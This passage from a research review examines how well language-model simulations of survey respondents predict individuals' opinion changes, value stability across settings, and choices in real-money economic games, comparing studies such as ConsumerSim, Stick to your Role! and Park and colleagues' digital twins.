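ConsumerSim was much worse at predicting which individuals would change. The raw correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.303, but most of that came from regression to the mean. A very high score usually reflects some luck that is unlikely to repeat. If scores correlate at 0.76 between interviews, someone who is 20 points above the average will probably be about 15 points above it next time, even if their views haven't changed.

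Simulated changes depend on the starting point too, because a person who has already chosen the most favorable answers can only move down. Predicted and actual changes can therefore correlate even if the model knows nothing about who will react to the news. A partial correlation removes this effect by comparing people as if they had all started from the same score:

partial correlation = (r(simulated, actual) − r(simulated, start) × r(actual, start)) ÷ √[(1 − r(simulated, start)²) × (1 − r(actual, start)²)]

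Suppose the raw correlation between simulated and actual change is 0.30, and the starting score correlates at −0.50 with simulated change and −0.45 with actual change. The partial correlation, controlling for the starting score, is then (0.30 − 0.225) ÷ 0.77, or about 0.10. In the panel it was 0.089.

The table compares ConsumerSim with simpler forecasts of each person's change over the eight weeks. The regressions and the mean-reversion model were fitted to other participants' later answers, which were not available to ConsumerSim.

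| Forecast | Typical error, in index points | Partial correlation with actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 29.10 | |
| ConsumerSim | 27.72 | 0.089 |
| ConsumerSim with psychological and financial traits added | 28.14 | 0.040 |
| Everyone drifts toward the average | 25.14 | |
| Regression on demographics and economic circumstances | 25.43 | 0.034 |
| Regression with the same traits added | 24.93 | 0.168 |

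The partial correlation of 0.089 is probably not due to chance. The researchers randomly swapped predictions among people with similar starting scores, and only one of 1,000 such shuffles produced a correlation as high. But the predictions account for less than 1 percent of the variation in change among people who started from the same score. The partial correlation was 0.005 in the quiet first four weeks and 0.059 in the eventful second four. That would make sense if ConsumerSim can predict change only when public events cause it, but with about a thousand people, the difference could be due to chance.

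ConsumerSim did better than the regression on demographics and economic circumstances, the comparison Lin and colleagues emphasize, but that difference could also be due to chance. The results with added traits, which included optimism, pessimism, satisfaction with one's finances and the size of one's savings, are more relevant to life stories. Adding these traits to the regression raised its partial correlation from 0.034 to 0.168, so they help predict who will change. Adding the same information to the model's prompt lowered its partial correlation from 0.089 to 0.040.

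According to the argument for backstories, a life story should reveal things like optimism and money worries. Here the model received this information directly, and its predictions did not improve. A narrative might convey it more effectively than a list, but nobody has tested whether that improves predictions of people's later answers.

The group and individual results are compatible. Individual scores typically changed by about 29 points, so even a perfect forecast of an 11-point gap between two groups of equal size would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in individual change. Averaging over hundreds of people cancels most of the remaining variation, which makes the gap between groups visible. A simulation can therefore correctly show that Democrats became more confident than Republicans while giving almost no information about whether a particular Democrat did.

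### Simulated people among their peers

People also change their minds because of other people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) reran an experiment in which participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how others had rated it, and could then revise their own rating. They built twins of 341 participants from their demographics and personality scores, and showed each twin the same peer ratings its person had seen.

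The twins' first ratings were a poor match for those of the people they represented, with a correlation of 0.31 for the best of the 12 models. The twins then generally changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes were only weakly related to those of their people. The correlation between a participant's change in rating and the distance from their first rating to the peer average was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, often near 0.5. Proma and colleagues conclude that the models conform more than people do.

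Regression to the mean complicates this measure. A first rating that is above the peer average by chance will tend to fall on the second try even if the peers have no influence. The researchers deliberately made the models' answers more random, which could strengthen this effect. But the first rating was still in a model's context when it gave the second, which should have kept the two closer together. Some of the apparent conformity may therefore be noise, but probably not all of it. The prompts also contained nothing the participants had said about politics, so little in them would have kept a twin from conforming to its peers.

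A long conversation can weaken a simulated character even without any pressure. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models described their assigned characteristics consistently both within and between conversations. But between the 6th and 18th turns, ratings of how strongly the most intense characters came across in the models' writing fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale, while ratings of mild characters hardly changed. Language models did the rating, and the length of the texts may have affected their scores. Still, a simulated panel member could give the same answers in every wave while becoming less like the person in the prompt.

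### When the model changes between waves

A panel can last for decades, but a commercial language model rarely stays on sale for more than a few years, and its developer may update it in the meantime. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer American election surveys as respondents described in the prompt. They found that the same prompt produced significantly different results over a three-month period. A researcher who treated those results as two waves of a panel would have reported a shift in public opinion. *Polypersona* (2025) also names model updates as a threat to reproducing a simulated survey.

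Answers also change between versions of newer models. Zhang and Ma ran the vaccine question from Twin-2K-500 with two versions of DeepSeek V3. The share of twins who refused the vaccine was 1.3 percent with the older version and 9.4 percent with the newer one. If a researcher had switched versions between waves, refusals would have risen sevenfold even though the people and their data were the same. The researcher would not have seen this in the twins' overall accuracy, which was 72.0 percent with one version and 71.9 percent with the other.

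Switching to another company's model can also matter more than rewording the prompt. Lin and colleagues reran 20 eventful months of their index with four models. The average error ranged from 3.60 to 4.81 points across the models, while three rewordings of the prompt changed it by less than 0.01.

Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an open model and keeping it unchanged. Its training data won't cover later events, so they have to put the news in the prompt, and the pandemic twins give some reason to doubt that this is enough. If they use an updated model instead, they should have it answer the first-wave questions again. The difference between the old and new first-wave answers estimates how much of any later change comes from the update. But the newer model's training data may also include the second wave's events, or even its published results, so its first-wave answers could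 reflect things that nobody knew at the time.

### What a panel test of life stories would need

Some of the necessary data already exist. The Dutch LISS panel regularly asks the same people the same questions about politics, religion, health and personality. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* used panel members' answers from before 2023 to build prompts and predict their later answers. On the repeated questions, GPT-5.4 gave the person's exact answer 47.8 percent of the time without any personal information, and 53.1 percent of the time with a summary of the person and their most relevant earlier answers.

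For this test, though, the earlier answers came only from one-off surveys on other subjects. The prompt left out the person's answer from the last wave that included the question. The results therefore don't show whether the model could predict a change, or whether it would do better than repeating the person's last answer.

A decisive test would extend the comparison of invented stories, strangers' stories and people's own stories to at least three waves, several months apart, and add a two-week retest. Researchers would ask several questions about each value so that they could average the answers, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did. They would also record events in each participant's life between waves, such as a divorce or a lost job, because a story that stops at the first interview can't include them.

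One unchanged model would then predict each person's answers in later waves from their first-wave answers, either alone or with one of the three stories. Every prompt would contain the same news, and a second run would add the person's own recent events. Any forecast of change would have to be more accurate than both repeating the person's last answer and assuming a simple drift toward the average. ConsumerSim did not meet this standard.

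If a person's own account matters, their own story should predict changes in their answers better than a stranger's story does. If the model relies only on the profile, all four prompts should predict the same changes for everyone in a group, and the stories should not improve the predictions. The claim for invented stories is about populations, so it needs a different comparison. Without anyone's first-wave answers in the prompt, the invented population should reproduce the human correlations between all three waves and the share of people who switch sides.

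Such a test would need about 970 people to detect a partial correlation of 0.09 with 80 percent probability, roughly the number who completed Lin and colleagues' panel. It could need several thousand, each with a long interview, to distinguish two stories whose partial correlations differ by 0.05. Gallup's bank of about 1,000 interviewed panel members could show whether a person's own account predicts change at all, but it is probably too small to show whether a stranger's account predicts it equally well.

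## Whether stated values hold across settings and match choices

Values should hold across settings as well as over time. Someone who puts helping others first should show it when filling in a questionnaire, arguing about unemployment benefits or dividing money with a stranger. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) quotes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "trans-situational goals" that guide a person's life. A simulated respondent whose values appear only in its questionnaire answers does not have values in this sense.

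### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, and universalism. Neighboring values serve compatible goals. For example, a person who wants independence (self-direction) often also wants novelty (stimulation). Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who cares a lot about status and control (power) tends to care less about the welfare of all people and of nature (universalism). A later version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

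Psychologists usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes people in a sentence or two, such as someone who finds it important to take care of those close to them, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person from 1 to 6. One version has 40 descriptions for the ten values, and another has 57, three for each of the 19. Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers subtract a respondent's average rating from each score. If someone's average is 4.5, a 5 for benevolence becomes +0.5 and a 4 for power becomes −0.5.

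According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, researchers use this theory more often than any other to study the values in models' answers. The 21 personal values in Suchecki and Florès's profiles come from a short version of the same questionnaire. The circle is useful for testing simulations because researchers have found it in samples from many countries, so they know which values should go together.

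### Whether simulated people reproduce the circle

In an early test, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, 2024) gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model answered it 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt. The researchers mapped the correlations between the 19 values, placing values that tend to go together close to each other. They then rotated and resized the map to fit one from 53,472 people and added up the squared distances that remained, so a score of zero would mean identical maps.

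| Prompt | Distance from the human map, across models and settings |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| Title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Invented persona of two or three sentences | 0.22–0.58 |
| One stated value, such as obeying all rules and laws | 0.10–0.23 |

Stating one value gave by far the most reliable match. The models rated that value highest, its neighbors on the circle nearly as high, and the opposite values lowest. This shows that they can infer a whole set of values from one, which a simulation of a person requires. But every simulated person had one ruling value, which up to 53 percent of real people lack.

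Of these prompts, the invented personas are the most like an invented backstory, though they are much shorter. With GPT-4, they matched the human map about as well as stated values did (0.22 to 0.25, compared with 0.22 to 0.23). With the smaller Llama model, they did much worse (0.58, compared with 0.16 to 0.18). So whether a short description produces a coherent set of values depends heavily on the model.

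Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended the work to seven models and to behavior. To represent people without a dominant value, they added answers the models gave without any stated value. This raised the average similarity to the human circle from 79 to 83, where 100 is a perfect match. They also gave the simulated people five questionnaires and games about charity, helping, personality and everyday actions. Among humans, for example, people who value benevolence tend to help others more. The researchers compared the simulated people's table of such correlations with the human table. The two tables correlated at 0.78 on average for a game about giving to charity, but only 0.39 for a questionnaire on helping and sharing.

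This is good evidence that models can connect values to the behavior people associate with them. However, most of the behavior was self-reported by the simulated people. And because the comparison uses correlations across a population, it can't show whether any simulated person would act as a particular real one does.

One variation, more relevant to people's own accounts, replaced the stated value in the prompt with a values questionnaire that another run of the model had filled in. The average match with human value–behavior patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B's match rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.56 to 0.17. A prompt can contain someone's values in full and still have little effect if the model doesn't infer what the answers imply for other situations.

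### The same character after different conversations

People's values should not depend on whether they have just been talking about chess or poetry. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for 21 models playing 60 characters from Tolkien's novels or 50 real-world figures. Each character had a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then filled in the 40-item questionnaire.

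The researchers measured stability in two ways. Rank-order stability is high if the characters who value tradition most after talking about chess also value it most after talking about poetry. Ipsative stability is high if one character's values stay in the same order, for instance with tradition above benevolence each time. A model that gives every character the same values can still have perfect ipsative stability, so the two measures differ in a similar way to individual-level and profile correlations in digital twins.

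The most stable model, a version of Mixtral, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and about 0.50 for the real figures. The researchers cite higher stability in humans, at 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The characters' values were thus less stable across changes of topic than people's values are across years of growing up. Some of this instability was probably chance, because the models answered with their usual randomness and the answer options appeared in a different order each time.

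Longer conversations made the problem worse. With Mixtral, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters had become more alike rather than erratic, and all ranked their values in much the same order.

People's stated values also change with context. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants who discussed a dilemma with a language model then gave more weight to personal goals such as achievement and power. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale and was gone by a later phase without a model. A simulated person whose values never changed would therefore also be unrealistic. But if everyone's values shift in the same direction by a similar amount, their rank order stays the same, so this finding doesn't explain the low rank-order stability of the Tolkien characters.

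### Values in what a simulated person says

A questionnaire asks about values directly, but in conversation they have to be inferred from what someone argues for. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built about 1,200 simulated people from respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed each respondent on two scales based on their survey answers, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The prompt contained these positions, demographic details and a randomly assigned conversational style. The simulated people then discussed subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and another model judged which values they had expressed.

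In their first two conversations, only 44 to 45 percent of the people simulated with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly expressed their assigned values. With Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, it was 32 percent. Over all their conversations, only 2 to 6 percent drifted from where they had started. A test that measured only drift would therefore have rated these simulations as excellent, even though most did not clearly express their assigned values at the start.

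Some of the failures may come from the test. A debate about water limits gives a religious traditionalist few chances to express their values, and the researchers treat the percentages as approximate because judging values from conversation is subjective. The instructions also conflicted. Telling the model to argue persuasively raised the odds of failure by a factor of three to five, perhaps because it chose arguments likely to win instead of arguments that fit the character.

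Demographic details also seemed to make the simulated people less likely to express their assigned values. When Atif and colleagues removed these details for 82 of them and kept only the assigned values, 71 percent expressed those values with GPT-4o and 68 percent with Gemini. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the smaller group contained fewer people with moderate values, whom the models represented badly. Still, the result fits Suchecki and Florès's view that a model builds a typical answer from the profile. The typical answer for someone's age, country and religion may have overridden that person's own survey answers.

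*Stable Personas* compares how simulated people rate themselves with how observers rate them. The trait was attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but the design would work equally well for values. Seven models played people with strong, moderate or mild symptoms, who each described a typical workday and completed a clinical questionnaire. Three of the models also served as observers, rating the descriptions without seeing the instructions behind them. On a scale from 0 to 36, simulated people with strong symptoms rated themselves at 29 on average, while the observers rated them at 20.

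The gap between reported and observed symptoms was widest when the prompt described no person. The models reported moderate symptoms (14.7), but raters saw almost none in their workdays (2.2). Five psychologists rated 20 of the workdays and agreed closely with the model raters, so the low observer scores are probably not just an error in the automated ratings.

Over long conversations, observers' ratings of strong symptoms fell by between 1.6 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 5.5 points (GPT-5.1). The self-ratings stayed steady, but the models only had to repeat the symptoms, which were in the prompt each time they filled in the questionnaire. Observers and patients often disagree about real ADHD too, because observers can't see the effort of concentrating. The conversation partner also asked simple questions and offered no opinions, which gave the characters little to react to.

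Yun and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using casual conversation to predict questionnaire answers. Twenty people chatted with a bot for a month, writing about 159 messages each on average, and a model then used the chats to fill in the 57-item values questionnaire as each person would. Its answers agreed moderately with people's own, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Ordinary conversation therefore gives some evidence of a person's values, though people may talk more readily about their plans and frustrations than about the customs they follow without thinking.

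### Choices with real money

The most demanding evidence comes from Park and colleagues' work, in which participants played five economic games for real payments. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say. In the trust game, the first player sends money, the amount increases before the second player receives it, and the second decides how much to return. Participants played both roles, which counted as two games. The other two were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each player earns more by not cooperating. Each person's simulation faced the same decisions, and the researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

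| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic attributes | 0.27 |
| Simulation from a short self-written paragraph | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 0.28 |
| Simulation from survey answers | 0.29 |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 0.21 |

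The small differences between the simulations could be due to chance, and no simulation was meaningfully better than predicting the average choice for everyone. A two-hour interview made the simulations better at predicting people's answers to opinion questions, but not their choices in the games. It may have lowered the correlation between simulated and actual choices, which was 0.56 to 0.57 with demographics or the short paragraph, but 0.45 to 0.50 with interviews or survey answers. The decline was statistically reliable for the two prompts that included survey answers, but not for the interview alone.

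The simulated players were also hyper-rational, meaning their choices were closer than people's to the one that earns the most money. On the researchers' index of hyper-rationality, people scored 0.013. Simulations scored 0.042 with demographics and 0.043 with the interview and survey answers, so the richer accounts did not reduce it.

Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people understand themselves and which values they express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. They cite research in which the prospect of a good reputation increased generosity more among fairly selfish people than among generous ones. Two people could give equally in public for different reasons, and only one would still give in private. They propose adding records of what people do, or hypothetical choices about dividing money, which measure how much someone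 cares about another person's gain.

Their explanation concerns what the interviews leave out, but the hyper-rationality suggests that the model is also a cause. Simulations with only demographics had the same tendency, so the interviews did not introduce it. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering and had nothing at stake, whereas the participants were deciding about their own money. It may have worked out the best move instead of predicting what the person would do.

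Training didn't solve the problem either. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' choices. The error fell to 0.24 with people's own accounts and 0.25 with demographics alone, but the model gave nearly everyone the same answer, and its contributions were too high instead of too low. So the lower error doesn't mean the model could distinguish generous people from others.

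### How well people's own values predict their choices

This standard is arguably unfair, because people don't always act on their values either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared stated values with choices in dilemmas from Reddit posts about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. Each question offered four courses of action, each representing a different Schwartz value. The values that 47 Americans endorsed on the 40-item questionnaire correlated at only 0.41 with the values their choices expressed. For ten models without assigned characters, the average correlation was 0.32.

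The difference between 0.41 and 0.32 means little, since each correlation covers only ten values. The human figure also compares the group's average scores, so it doesn't show how well one person's values predict that person's choices. But it supports the view that endorsing a value is different from acting on it. A good simulation should therefore reproduce the loose connection between the two that humans show. If its every choice followed from its stated values, it would be too predictable, like the simulated Democrats who always agreed with their party.

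Kovač and colleagues had their Tolkien characters decide how many of ten coins to give a beggar. With the more stable models, characters who valued benevolence gave more and those who valued power gave less, as expected. The correlations stayed below 0.3, but that isn't obviously weaker than one would find among people. The characters' inconsistency is a clearer failure, since even with the most stable model, the correlation between their donations after different conversations was only 0.31.

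The objection can't fully account for Park and colleagues' result. When participants played the games again, their choices correlated at 0.90 with their earlier ones, so they depended largely on something that lasted at least two weeks. Either the interviews and surveys didn't capture it, or the model didn't use it. Measured by average error, there was less room for improvement, because participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between sessions and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by only 0.28.

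Huang and colleagues also found that the values expressed in choices varied far less among models than among people. These values correlated at 0.99 or higher between every pair of the ten models, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Yet the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with the human average.

Four models chose the option that best represented a given value 88.7 percent of the time on average. Their accuracy fell slightly when the researchers asked them to answer as a person who holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average drop, 3.9 percentage points. So simulations probably don't fail mainly because models have difficulty recognizing which action fits a value.

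*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a weaker match between personality traits and behavior. Only about 24 percent of the links between models' self-reported traits and their behavior in tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction expected from humans, where chance would give 50 percent. Yehudai and colleagues found a much closer match, but their results don't contradict this. They put a strong value in the prompt and mostly measured behavior with further questionnaires, which a model can answer consistently without acting in line with its answers.

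### Identity as a changing state

The research so far treats a person's values as something a prompt can describe once and for all. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that this is the basic mistake. The same woman may be formal as a manager and playful as a mother, and the situation determines which of these identities is active. They write behavior as:

behavior = f(stable traits, active identity, situation) + chance

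A fixed prompt supplies the traits, and the researcher's question supplies the situation, but neither specifies which identity this person would adopt. Harry and Feng give the example of a flood warning. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbor knocks. Another resident with the same distrust might ignore both.

Their proof that richer personas can't solve this starts from the fact that a simulation with a fixed persona can depend only on the persona, the situation and chance. They then assume that neither the persona nor the situations a person ends up in contain any information about how that person's reactions differ from those of similar people. Under that assumption, the simulated reactions can't correlate with those differences.

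The proof depends mainly on the second assumption. This assumption is reasonable for a list of demographics, and for an invented backstory, which contains nothing about the respondent it is paired with beyond the shared attributes, but it is much less reasonable for a person's own account. Someone who tells an interviewer that they ignore official warnings but trust their neighbors has supplied the information that the proof assumes is missing. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from a person's own behavior in several settings would violate the assumption.

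The same objection applies to their alternative. Their system first selects an identity, such as parent or skeptic, and then has the model act it out. It bases this choice on the person's stable traits and the situation, so it too lacks information about that person's unusual reactions unless someone has supplied it.

Harry and Feng tested their system with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three different forums. They compared personality scores for the real posts with the ratings the model gave when it answered as each user in each forum. In the real posts, stable differences between people accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation. With two kinds of fixed persona, they accounted for 91 and 80 percent, so a simulated user's ratings hardly changed from one forum to another. Harry and Feng's system reduced this to 29 percent, but the added changes did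 not match the reactions specific to each real person. Its correlation with those reactions was 0.004, compared with about 0.03 for the fixed personas.

People can have lasting character despite the 1 percent figure, because a single post is a poor measure of personality and any error in scoring it counts as variation within the person. The human values in Kovač and colleagues' comparison, which had a stability of 0.66 over eight years, came from a questionnaire that averages several answers about what matters to someone in general. A person can value kindness for decades and still be rude in some forums.

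The identity argument is therefore more a criticism of what researchers put in the prompt than of the idea that people have lasting values. An interview that covers only general beliefs gives the model little evidence of when a person acts on them. An account of what the person did at work, at home and with strangers would give it some. To test whether this helps, researchers could record each participant's choices in several settings and leave one setting out of the prompt. They could then check whether the simulation predicts the person's choice in that setting better than it would if given someone else's record.
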